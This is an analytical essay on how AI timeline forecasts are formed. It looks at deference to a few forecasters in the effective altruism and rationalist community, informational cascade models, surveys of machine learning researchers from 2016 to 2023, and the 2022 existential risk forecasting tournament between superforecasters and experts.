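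A researcher who had worked at a Berkeley centre funded by Open Philanthropy recalled in the thread that one of the funder's staff had refused to give an opinion, because the staff member didn't want grantees to fit their beliefs to the funder's. This suggests that the funder saw the danger and tried to avoid it, although one refusal achieves little when the funder's reports are public. Another commenter described a private talk in 2018 at which people close to the funder took short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality, for fear of drawing others into AI development. If that memory is accurate, the estimates published at the time were skewed toward later dates than people in the network believed.

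All of this is testimony, much of it given years after the event and by people with a stake in the answer. A proper test would compare the timelines grant winners recorded before and after their award with those of applicants who narrowly missed one. If the winners moved toward the funder's view and the others did not, the grant would be the likely cause. Researchers could also ask grantees for an anonymous estimate and a signed one, and see whether they differ. No study of either kind seems to have been published, so there is no good evidence on whether Open Philanthropy's money has shifted anyone's timelines.

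Even a clear shift in grantees' estimates would not settle how correlated their errors are, because grantees who moved toward a correct estimate would agree more and err less. Views under this one funder also vary widely. Its staff favoured dates around 2050, while the superforecasters in studies by an institute it supports have tended to expect slower progress than the network does. A shared funder is a reason to check for shared errors, but the overlap in authors and inputs behind Karnofsky's estimate is much stronger evidence of them than any of the grants.

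The researcher from the Berkeley centre replied to Yudkowsky that some communities did defer heavily to Open Philanthropy on timelines, but probably because they regarded its staff as good thinkers, not because of its money. The researcher wrote that readers of the rationalist forums deferred to Yudkowsky for much the same reason, and that both groups tend to underestimate how much they defer.

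## A 2022 survey of whom forum readers follow on AI timelines

People who quote an AI timeline often got it from someone else. Sam Clarke, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, raised this in an October 2022 EA Forum post, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*. Clarke (2022) suspected that only a small fraction of the people who reported timelines had put in the effort to form independent impressions. The rest might be treating each other's dates as separate evidence, when "all our knowledge about timelines stems from the same (e.g.) ten people".

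Clarke expected several harms. People would be overconfident in their estimates because they would think they had more evidence than they did. The community could come to regard the question as mostly settled because its members kept hearing the same views. Groups whose members talked mainly to each other might converge on similar dates for no good reason, though Clarke added that it can be useful for different groups to plan for different dates. People might also choose badly whom to follow, since others can't check a method that isn't described. Clarke advised people to say whom they are deferring to, and how, instead of just "median 2040", and considered "I don't know who to defer to" a perfectly good answer.

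One commenter had seen something similar in 2018. More than a dozen people told the commenter that AI would soon reach a certain milestone. When asked why, they said that smart people they trusted had told them so. The commenter asked some of those trusted people, who had heard it from others and from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, but the matching forecasts may have provided little more evidence than a single forecast.

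Other commenters disagreed about what counts as deference. One wrote that in formal epistemology, deferring to someone can mean adopting their probability outright, whereas forum users often mean only moving toward it. Another pointed out that the community doesn't count accepting an argument you find convincing as deference, so people don't have to form their independent impressions in isolation. Two people's independent impressions can therefore share errors, for example if both found Cotra's report convincing.

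### What the survey found

Clarke's post included a survey, suggested by Kokotajlo, that asked people to name in order the three sources they deferred to most on AI timelines. It received answers from 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong. Clarke (2023), in *Deference on AI timelines*, reported that the two most common answers were Cotra and the respondents' own "inside view", or independent impression, each given at least twice as often as any other answer. Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano came next, each named at least about twice as often as anyone further down. Cotra was therefore named at least about four times as often as anyone below these four. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order slightly but not the overall picture.

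Clarke and a collaborator, mccaffary, then grouped the answers because some of the people named had highly correlated views. mccaffary's *AI timelines deference* gives co-writing a report and repeatedly expressing similar views in public as signs of such correlation. The "Open Philanthropy cluster" contained Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the biological anchors report, which some respondents had named instead of its author. Yudkowsky and MIRI formed a second cluster, Kokotajlo alone a third, and "inside view" a fourth. Everyone else went into a fifth.

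The sources were probably even less separate than these clusters suggest. Kokotajlo used Cotra's framework, so four of the five most popular people, all but Yudkowsky, either belonged to the Open Philanthropy cluster or relied on its best-known model.

The survey gives Clarke's worry some support. A handful of people had far more influence than anyone else, although Clarke was surprised by how many different names came up and how many respondents claimed an inside view. The survey can't show how correlated the respondents' errors were, because Clarke asked only for names, not for dates or how much weight each name got. It is also better evidence about the people who read timeline estimates than about those who publish them. If a poll of forum users produces a narrow range of dates, the survey is a good reason not to count every user as a separate source, but it doesn't show whether Cotra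 and Yudkowsky are independent of each other.

Anyone could answer, and Clarke advertised the survey in a post about deference, so the 91 respondents are unlikely to represent forum users. Clarke also suspected that people with inside views were more eager to respond, because "it's cool to say you have inside views". One commenter, jtm, thought this could happen even in an anonymous survey, since people may not want to admit to themselves that they have no view of their own. jtm suggested the title "Who do people claim to defer to?"

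The survey probably also missed some deference. Clarke suspected that some of the less popular names were themselves deferring to people in the main clusters. If a respondent named Cotra, a friend and a blogger, and the last two both followed Cotra, the three names would amount to one source. An answer of "inside view" can also hide deference. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Deference on AI timelines* couldn't remember whether they had given that answer but thought it likely. They wrote that what they really had at the time was confusion, strong intuitions and beliefs picked up from the people around them. Cotra's 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's five to seven years had "trickled down" to them, although they would have given both forecasts less weight if they had been seeing them for the first time.

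Respondents gave less weight than Clarke expected to Metaculus and to surveys of machine learning researchers. Clarke approved, because many of the researchers had given inconsistent answers and forecasting AGI is not their job. These are reasonable concerns about accuracy, but both sources also draw on many people outside the network, so respondents who ignored them lost some of the most independent evidence. Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, noted that Epoch AI had given more weight to Metaculus and to the forecasting group Samotsvety, and less to Cotra.

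### How a cascade forms

Economists have a model of how a crowd can agree based on very little evidence. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, define an informational cascade as a situation where a person's best choice, after seeing what others did, is to copy them regardless of private information. People in the model act rationally and have no desire to conform.

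Suppose people take turns saying whether AGI will arrive by 2040, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely at the start. Each person has one private piece of evidence, which points to the right answer 60% of the time. They hear the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them. If everything they know favors neither answer, they go with their own evidence.

Ann speaks first and reports what her evidence suggests, say "yes". Bob can work out what Ann's evidence was. If his also points to "yes", he agrees. If it points to "no", the two pieces cancel out, so he follows his own and says "no". Either way, everyone listening learns what Bob's evidence was.

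Now suppose that Ann and Bob both said "yes" and it is Carol's turn. Even if her evidence points to "no", it is outnumbered two to one, so she says "yes". Dan therefore can't infer anything about her evidence from her verdict. He is in the same position she was in and also says "yes", as does everyone after him. If Ann and Bob had disagreed, their evidence would have cancelled out and Carol would have decided as if she were the first to speak.

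The chance that the first two people are both right is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the chance that they are both wrong is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. In the remaining 48% of cases they disagree and the process restarts with the next pair. The chance that the crowd settles on the wrong answer is therefore

0.16 / (0.36 + 0.16) ≈ 31%

The size of the crowd makes no difference, whether it has a hundred members or a million. A cascade also starts quickly, and the chance that ten people speak without starting one is about 2.5%. If 101 people with the same evidence had voted simultaneously, the majority would have been wrong only about 2% of the time. Carol and Dan are still right to copy, since someone who relies on their own evidence alone is wrong 40% of the time. But a thousand people saying "yes" after Ann and Bob add no evidence to what those two said, and a listener who understood this would put the probability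 that "yes" is correct at only 69%.

In the 1992 paper, people toss a coin when the evidence is balanced, which raises the chance of a wrong cascade to about 37%. Bob might now say "yes" because of the coin, so his agreement is weaker evidence, but Carol still follows it. A later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), points out that a little overconfidence can help the group. If Bob slightly overrates his own evidence, he follows it instead of tossing a coin, and everyone after him learns something.

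A respected first speaker makes the group more likely to be wrong. If Ann's evidence is right 61% of the time and everyone else's 60%, Bob should copy her even when his own evidence disagrees, and so should everyone after him. The group is then wrong 39% of the time instead of 31%, even though one member is better informed. Bikhchandani and colleagues call people like Ann "fashion leaders". According to the Talmud, judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority, which reduced the influence of senior judges on the rest. A group discussing timelines could do the same by asking its newest members first and whoever wrote the best-known report last.

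Cascades are also fragile. After two matching verdicts, one new piece of public evidence against them, no stronger than each person's own, is enough to make the next speaker rely on their own evidence again. A community that has agreed on a date for years may therefore change its mind quickly without being careless about the new evidence, because the old agreement may have rested on very little evidence.

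### Probabilities, reasons and double counting

Forum users usually give dates or probabilities instead of a plain "yes" or "no", which makes a complete cascade less likely. If Ann and Bob both have evidence for "yes", Bob will say 69%. Carol will then say 77% if her evidence also supports "yes" and 60% if it doesn't, so Dan can still tell which evidence she had. The group keeps learning as long as each answer changes at least slightly with the speaker's own evidence.

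However, rounding can bring the problem back. Bikhchandani and colleagues consider people who must choose from a limited number of evenly spaced probabilities. When the evidence is right 70% of the time, offering five options instead of three cuts the typical error of the final answer from 0.5 to less than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the evidence is right only 51% of the time, even 49 options work no better than three. Those options are about two percentage points apart, so the first speaker rounds 51% to 50%, nobody learns anything from the answer, and everyone else does the same. Evidence about AI timelines is often weak, and people like to give round numbers such as 2040 or 50%, so rounding may hide much of that evidence.

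Precise probabilities do not prevent double counting either. Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, study people who assume that everyone before them acted only on private information. They give too much weight to the people who acted first, whose evidence also influenced everyone in between. They can become fully confident of the wrong answer even where rational people would not, and may do worse on average than if they had observed no one. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) give the example of a shopper who thinks that each customer buying a popular new product has separate good news about it.

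A comment on Clarke's post shows how easily this could happen with timelines. It recommends that someone with no evidence multiply their prior odds by the odds another person gives. That is sensible with one adviser, but suppose Ann has evidence for a probability of 60%, and five people with no evidence, each starting from even odds, take turns applying the rule to everyone who has already spoken. The first says 60%, and the next four say 69%, 84%, 96% and 99.8%, even though the only evidence is still Ann's.

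Giving reasons helps more than giving exact numbers, because listeners can then tell when several estimates rest on the same model and count it only once. Clarke's advice to name the people you follow also helps listeners do this to some extent, even when you have no reasons to give. It works less well after a few retellings, when people remember the number but have forgotten where it came from.

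### Reasons taken on trust

Another commenter on Clarke's post argued that when someone gives technical reasons why AI is a certain number of years away, listeners may think they are weighing those reasons when they are really using them as an excuse to trust the speaker. The commenter called most such evidence "disguised testimonial evidence". Listeners may also hear only some of the relevant arguments, because the speaker doesn't mention the counterarguments or because they sought out that speaker for what he or she was likely to say.

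The comment's "nearly always disguised" seems too strong. Nobody can check every step of a long technical argument, and someone who understands most of it has learned more than someone who only copied the date. A useful test from the same discussion is that a person with a real model can name several things about the world that would change their estimate if they turned out differently. Somebody who accepts Cotra's approach, for example, should be able to say how their date would move if computing prices stopped falling. In one of Clarke's examples, a person spends half an hour putting their own numbers into the biological anchors model and gets a median of 2030. That person chose the numbers but not the model's structure, and admits to not knowing whether they accept all its assumptions.

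People can also reject a view because of who holds it, which another commenter called "anti-deference". The commenter's example was Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who argues that deep learning cannot lead to AGI. If people in AI safety don't take Marcus seriously, hearing his argument might make them even more confident that AGI is near. The commenter thought the community might also be ignoring whole fields, including mainstream cognitive science and the history of technology. If many people dismiss the same outsiders without considering their arguments, those people's errors will be correlated even if they don't follow the same forecasters.

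### Whether deference made timelines too long

A cascade can make a community's dates too early or too late, and the model doesn't predict which. In one forum exchange, a participant objected to someone calling timelines of 20 years or more "long", because this presented a private view as the consensus and could start a cascade. The reply was that cascades were one of the main reasons people's timelines were as *long* as they were. Kokotajlo almost certainly wrote the reply, because it mentions "my +12 OOMs post" and he wrote *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (Kokotajlo, 2021), which imagines what would have happened if computers had become a trillion times faster in 2016.

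Kokotajlo offered two pieces of evidence and called both weak. He had asked readers of that post for their inside views and their "all things considered" views, which also take account of what other people think. The inside views were notably earlier. He also said that people who expected AI within 15 years often kept quiet in public or were evasive about their arguments, because they thought spreading the information could be dangerous. He added that early dates carry more stigma because the public regards them as crazier.

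The poll is more useful evidence because it separates people's own views from their deference. It suggests that deference made these readers' dates later, but they had chosen to read a post arguing for early dates, so they may have started with earlier ones than most of the community. Deference tends to pull people toward the middle, so someone who started with a late date could have moved earlier. It also matters whom they deferred to. If they moved because of Cotra's median of 2050, a single report may have shifted many people at once. If they moved because machine learning researchers gave later dates, they were using evidence from outside the network, which is usually a good idea.

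The silence of people with early dates is a selection effect rather than a cascade, but it could help start one, since newcomers would hear mostly later dates and repeat them. This explanation fits the private talk in 2018 at which people close to Open Philanthropy demanded confidentiality about short timelines. Later events have also favoured Kokotajlo's side. Cotra moved to earlier dates in 2022, and Todd found that most forecasters had recently underestimated AI progress. This makes it more likely that the dates people deferred to were too late, though it doesn't show that deference was the reason.

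*Why should I have opinions about AI timelines* (2026) recounts how its writer changed their mind about deferring to other forecasters. They had thought it hopeless to compete with people like Cotra and Kokotajlo, and had considered, only half joking, assigning a forecaster to each face of a die and planning a career around whichever came up. They changed their mind partly because surveys and prediction markets depend on participants' independence, so mass deference damages the sources that everybody else relies on. They also argued that there is no neutral way to defer, since following superforecasters gives priority to track records and following the heads of AI companies gives priority to inside information. They concluded that people should learn the arguments well enough to choose whom to trust, though not everyone needs to start from nothing.

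A commenter on *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, said that to avoid "deference cascades" they usually state numbers close to what they would believe without deferring to anyone. They gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. Deferring would make their median somewhat later but also raise their probability of very early dates. They admitted that their own view is hard to separate from deference, because it comes from talking to a wide range of people.

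Nobody seems to have repeated Clarke's survey. A new one could ask respondents for two dates, one that defers to other people's views and one that doesn't, and ask whose views explain any difference. The commenter who recommended multiplying odds also suggested asking people for a probability, showing them someone else's, and seeing how far they move. Researchers could extend this by showing some participants three forecasts from people who had all used the same report, and other participants three forecasts from people who had used different reports. If both groups were told where the forecasts came from and still moved equally far, participants would be double counting the shared report.

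## Surveys of machine learning researchers

Most people who publish at machine learning conferences have no known tie to the network. Since 2016, survey teams have asked thousands of them when machines will outperform people, and their answers are the largest set of AI timeline estimates from outside the network. The survey teams are closer to it. Katja Grace, who led the surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023, works at AI Impacts, which Open Philanthropy funds, and four of the seven people who wrote up the 2019 survey had posts at Clarke's institute, GovAI.

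An earlier poll shows how much a survey's results depend on whom the team invites. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported a median date between 2040 and 2050, from answers collected in 2012 and 2013 at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Walsh (2017) pointed out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that 72 of their 170 respondents came from a conference on AGI and only 29 were among the 100 most cited researchers in AI. The AGI groups also gave the earliest dates, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2019). Most people who attend a conference on AGI have already decided that it is worth working on, so their dates reflect selection. The later teams largely avoided this by writing to every author they could reach from certain conferences, whether or not the author cared about AGI.

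### Four surveys of conference authors

Grace and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, contacted everyone who published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts used the same definition in 2022 and 2023, and in 2023 it invited authors from six venues instead of two. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey.

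Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues ran the 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), and asked their new respondents about an easier target: machines that can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) cautions that changes like this make much of the 2019 data hard to compare with the 2022 results.

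| Survey | Authors contacted | Answered | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 (21%) | 2061 |
| 2019 | 2,652 | 524 (20%), of whom 296 gave usable forecasts | 2060 |
| 2022 | about 4,300 | 738 (about 17%) | 2060 |
| 2023 | about 20,000 | 2,778 (15%), of whom 1,714 gave this date | 2047 |

Some respondents named the years by which they gave the event a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and others estimated its probability within, for example, 10, 20 and 50 years. The teams fitted a curve to each person's answers and combined the curves. The median date is the year in which the combined curve reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the combining involve judgement calls. For instance, Zhang and colleagues' method changes the 2016 median from 2061 to 2058. In 2023, the median was 17 years away among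 researchers who named years and 34 years away among those who gave probabilities, so a small gap between two groups may come from the question wording alone.

The median forecast barely changed between 2016 and 2019, going from 2058 to 2060 by Zhang and colleagues' method, even though the 2019 target was easier. The team also wrote again to the 352 people who had answered in 2016, using the original definition. 84 people replied, and the team could match 49 of them with their earlier answers. The median for these 49 moved from 2062 to 2076, or from 46 years away to 57. With so few people the change was not statistically significant, but it gives no sign that researchers were moving toward earlier dates.

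### The fall from 2060 to 2047

The 2022 survey closed on 3 August with a median one year earlier than in 2016. Fourteen months later, the median had moved 13 years earlier. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues tested this shift among respondents who had named years, in the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors*, and found that chance would produce one so large about once in 10,000 times. The addition of new venues did not cause the shift, because researchers who had published in them gave similar answers to those from NeurIPS and ICML.

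In those fourteen months, OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and governments had begun to debate how to regulate AI. Thousands of people had also signed open letters about the dangers of AI, published by the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, two organisations close to the network. Anyone could try the new models and judge for themselves, but the letters carried some of the network's views to researchers who had never visited its forums.

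Two surveys are not enough to separate these influences, but the timing suggests that researchers were responding to the models. By the summer of 2022, Cotra's report had been public for almost two years, and Cotra moved to earlier dates that year. If researchers had been following the network, their median should have started to fall before ChatGPT came out, but it had barely moved. They may have followed with a delay, since ChatGPT also brought the network's arguments a much larger audience. A simpler explanation is that they changed their minds because they saw what the models could do.

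The answers about specific tasks complicate this explanation. Both surveys covered 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a convincing new song in a particular artist's style. The expected dates for these moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Most of the tasks were expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move, but the time remaining also shrank by a much smaller proportion than the roughly one-third drop for the overall date. The reverse happened in 2019, when researchers moved their expected date for AI writing a bestselling novel from 2059 to 2034 but did not change their overall date.

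Researchers therefore don't seem to work out the overall date from the specific tasks. The overall date is probably closer to a general impression of how fast the field is moving, which a famous product or a public debate can change for thousands of people at once. If ChatGPT moved the researchers' dates and also encouraged the network's forecasters, the two groups have relied more on the same evidence since 2022 than before, and their errors are more likely to be correlated.

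### Who chooses to answer

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not respond, and members of the network had more reason than most to respond. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Grace acknowledges that people who work on AI safety are probably overrepresented, and recalls that a handful wrote in to check that their colleagues had been invited. To limit this bias, the team paid respondents and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress".

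The survey also puts a rough upper limit on how far the AI safety community could have shifted its result. Only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and nearly everyone in that community would presumably have said so. The team averages respondents' probability curves, so even if all 10.3% were certain of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, the other respondents must have given it an average chance of about 44% for the overall figure to reach 50%.

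Some people may decline to take part for the opposite reason. In 2024 AI Impacts asked non-respondents why they had declined, and twelve replied. Two said that, among other motives, they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research, such as attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Twelve replies are very few, but even if a tenth of the non-respondents in 2023 had felt this way, they would have been only about 9% of everyone invited.

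Both teams also compared respondents with non-respondents. Zhang and colleagues found that respondents had a lower h-index, a measure of how much a researcher publishes and is cited, and were more likely to work in universities than in industry. In 2023, women took part at about 66% of the overall rate and people with a first degree from Asia at 84%. Researchers who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than everyone else, so correcting for their lower response rate would make the 2047 median earlier, probably by less than two years.

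These comparisons use facts that a survey team can look up, such as where someone studied, so they can't show whether the people who ignored the invitation had different opinions about AGI. AI Impacts came closer to testing this in one comparison of extinction risk estimates. Respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk, 5%, as the whole group. Repeating that comparison for the 2047 date would be easy and more useful here.

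In 2022 Grace also tested informally whether the organisers' names attracted people, by sending invitations with different combinations of logos and affiliations, including Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI and AI Impacts. Every combination got an initial response rate of 8–9%. Grace stresses that this was not a careful experiment. The mix of respondents could also have differed despite the similar rates, if MIRI's logo attracted some researchers and put off as many others.

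The surveys contain very little else about respondents' ties to the network. In the 2024 comments, four people mentioned Grace by name, and two of them said they were familiar with Grace. None of the teams appears to have asked respondents whether they read LessWrong, whose timelines they had seen or who paid for their research. Calling the group "mostly outside the network" is therefore an inference from how the teams chose it and from the 10.3%. That inference doesn't show how many respondents had picked up a date from someone inside the network.

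### Who writes the questions

A small group of people designed all four surveys. Zhang and Allan Dafoe worked on both the 2016 and 2019 surveys, and AI Impacts kept nearly all the 2016 questions in 2022 and 2023. Müller and Bostrom had used the term "high-level machine intelligence" even earlier. If the concept confuses respondents, or leads them to imagine something other than what was meant, all of these surveys will share the resulting error, and comparing them will not reveal it. They should therefore not count as four independent sources, even though different people answered. Repeating the questions does, however, rule out a change in them as the cause of the fall from 2060 to 2047.

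There is little sign that the organisers' views biased the answers toward early dates. Three surveys in a row produced medians around 2060, later than Cotra's. Walsh, who had no part in those surveys, questioned AI researchers, robotics researchers and readers of an online article about a poker-playing program. The readers' median was 2039, and the experts gave much later dates. Researchers therefore gave late dates to an outside surveyor too, although Walsh asked about the same concept, high-level machine intelligence.

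### How far apart researchers and the network are

Around 2020 the gap was modest. The researchers' median was 2060, against Cotra's 2050 for transformative AI. The Metaculus users' median was also close to the researchers'. In January 2022 it was 2055 for the first general AI system, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025).

The gap appears to have grown since then, even though the researchers' estimate moved 13 years toward the network's. By June 2025 the Metaculus median was 2033. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a forecasting survey that drew 421 people between November 2024 and January 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them, admitting some simplification, as junior AI professionals whose views are common in the AI safety community. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives their median for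 human-level machine intelligence as 2030, which would be 17 years earlier than the conference authors' 2047. Epoch AI describes them as expecting it by 2040, which would make the gap only seven years. They were also forecasting only cognitive tasks, while the 2047 date covers physical work as well.

A bigger weakness of the comparison is that the 2047 median comes from a survey done in October 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still treats that survey as the latest large one of experts, and compares it with prediction markets and computation-based models that centre on the 2030s. If researchers' dates had fallen by another 13 years in the following twelve months, their median would have been 2034 by late 2024 and the gap would have almost disappeared. There is no particular reason to expect a second fall of that size, but nobody can rule it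 out. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024, but it still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025 and had posted none on its blog by May 2026.

Newer evidence is mostly about attitudes rather than timelines. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. Researchers can hold that view whatever date they expect, but the result suggests that concern about AI no longer reliably distinguishes the network from the rest of the field. LEAP is the best source of recent timeline estimates from a broad group of experts.

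Distance from the network doesn't seem to produce late dates by itself. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers with a first degree from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those who had studied in North America. If anything, they should have fewer ties to a community centred on London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Many may have moved since graduating, so this is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to attribute the whole gap to the network's influence.

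Surveying more researchers adds little independent evidence if their errors are correlated. At a correlation of only 0.1, the 352 answers from 2016 would count as 9.75 independent estimates and the 1,714 from 2023 as 9.95. How much the surveys add to the network's estimates depends mainly on how much of the researchers' shared error the network also has. By that standard, the 2022 median of 2060 is probably the most useful, because researchers gave it after Cotra's report and before ChatGPT, though Todd's scores suggest that date may have been too late.

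## The 2022 tournament between superforecasters and experts

The surveys of conference authors recorded when researchers expected advanced AI, but not whose timelines they had read. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) offers much better evidence on this because participants had to write down their reasons, several teams named the forecasts they had consulted, and people from inside and outside the network worked on the same teams.

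The tournament ran from June to October 2022. Participants estimated how likely AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers were to kill much or all of humanity, and answered dozens of related questions, including some on AI timelines. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes two groups with different claims to knowledge about the future: experts on these dangers, and superforecasters. The institute's full report lists 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reverses these figures, but the report's breakdown of the experts by field adds up to 80.

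### How the tournament worked

*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is a long interview with Karger, an economist and one of the tournament's organisers. Participants first answered alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts on separate teams to revise their answers. Next they merged these teams, so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants had to explain their numbers at every stage, and together they wrote more than five million words.

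Participants made their first forecasts privately, before hearing from their teammates, but this round is of limited use for studying AI timelines. Everyone had to answer the questions about existential risk, while each participant got only a random selection of the 45 other questions, with the option of answering more. Karger conceded that too few people had answered those other questions both early and late for a proper comparison.

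The organisers paid for accuracy, persuasion and predicting other people's forecasts. They set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, calculated with a scoring rule that gives people the highest expected payment when they report what they believe. Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes.

A bonus that would not arrive until 2100 would motivate nobody, however. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe existential risk as a field with "slow accuracy feedback", which makes ordinary tournaments a poor fit. On the long-run risk questions, participants therefore also predicted what superforecasters and experts would answer, and earned more the closer they came. Karger's team had tested this method on 1,500 members of the public, using short-range questions. A third answered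 without a reward for accuracy, a third earned money for being close to the truth, and a third for being close to superforecasters' answers. The two groups with rewards were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the group without.

Paying people to predict a group's answer rewards them for knowing the consensus, which is a problem when their forecasts are supposed to be independent. To avoid this, the organisers asked separately for each participant's own belief, and their report relies mainly on those answers. This left only a weak incentive to be accurate about distant dates. Hadshar calls the results the first incentivised AI timelines from superforecasters, but most of the forecasts will not come due before the last bonuses are paid in 2030.

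### Who took part and who paid

To find experts, the organisers wrote to universities, companies and organisations that work on existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. About 500 people applied. Analysts went through their publications and work histories and chose 32 experts on AI, 15 on long-run risks in general, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear risks and 9 on the climate. Karger called the result a "convenience sample" and acknowledged that the experts were younger and had more ties to effective altruism than people might expect of an expert panel.

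XPT participants answered questions about those ties. About 42% of the experts (roughly 34 people) had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters (roughly 8 people). In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

Going to a meetup is a weak tie, but the difference between the two groups is large enough to treat the experts as a group with strong links to the network and the superforecasters as mostly outsiders. It is less clear how this applies to AI timelines, because the 42% covers all 80 experts, including experts on nuclear weapons and climate. The share among the few AI experts who gave a date could be much higher or lower.

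The tournament had ties to the network. It was funded by the Musk Foundation, Elon Musk's charity, and the Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruist fund. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock's paper was published as a report of the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. Open Philanthropy had also supported Tetlock's planning work, though it made its large grant to the institute only after the forecasting had closed. These ties may have influenced which questions the organisers asked, but they can hardly have pushed the superforecasters toward early dates, since the superforecasters gave later dates than most people in the network.

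### What the two groups predicted

The organisers asked when "advanced AI" would exist, by which they meant a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to identify it as a machine, answer questions well across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. They also asked for the probability that Nick Bostrom, the author of *Superintelligence*, would affirm by a certain year that AGI existed.

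Between November 2022 and February 2023 the organisers also sent out a questionnaire that involved no payment or discussion. It defined AGI as a situation in which cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or in which AI transforms the world about as profoundly as that would. It defined transformative AI only by economic growth, requiring world output in some year to be more than 15% above the highest level of any earlier year.

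| Question | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| *People who answered* | *27–32* | *12–15* | *5* |
| Date of advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| 90% range for that date | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 | 2029–2100 |
| *People who answered* | *32–34* | *23–24* | *9* |
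| Questionnaire: AGI by 2070 | 13% | 25% | 20% |
| Questionnaire: transformative AI by 2070 | 3.8% | 16% | 15% |
| *People who answered* | *78* | *58–59* | *23* |

Hadshar reports that the AI experts' median forecast for advanced AI was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060. The gap was similar for when AI will have written three *New York Times* bestsellers, with medians of 2038 for the AI experts and 2050 for the superforecasters. Karger was struck by how much the groups agreed, since both expected AI to advance quickly. That reading is reasonable, because each group's 90% range for advanced AI spans more than 70 years, while their medians are only 14 years apart.

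When the tournament closed, the Metaculus median was 2028 for a weaker kind of AGI and 2040 for a stronger one. According to Hadshar, the XPT's definition of advanced AI was between these two in difficulty, so the superforecasters expected advanced AI at least 20 years later than Metaculus users did.

### Tension within the superforecasters' own answers

In the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In the questionnaire, the median superforecaster gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, despite the extra 20 years. Linear interpolation between the tournament figures for 2050 and 2100 gives about a 42% chance that Bostrom would affirm it by 2070, more than three times the questionnaire figure.

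The definitions may explain some of this. AI that can replace human workers cheaply in every job is a demanding standard, and superforecasters may have expected Bostrom to accept less. The samples also differed, since about 50 of the 78 superforecasters who filled in the questionnaire had never answered the Bostrom question. ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, at the start of the questionnaire period, is unlikely to be the reason, because if it had any effect, it would have made people expect AGI sooner.

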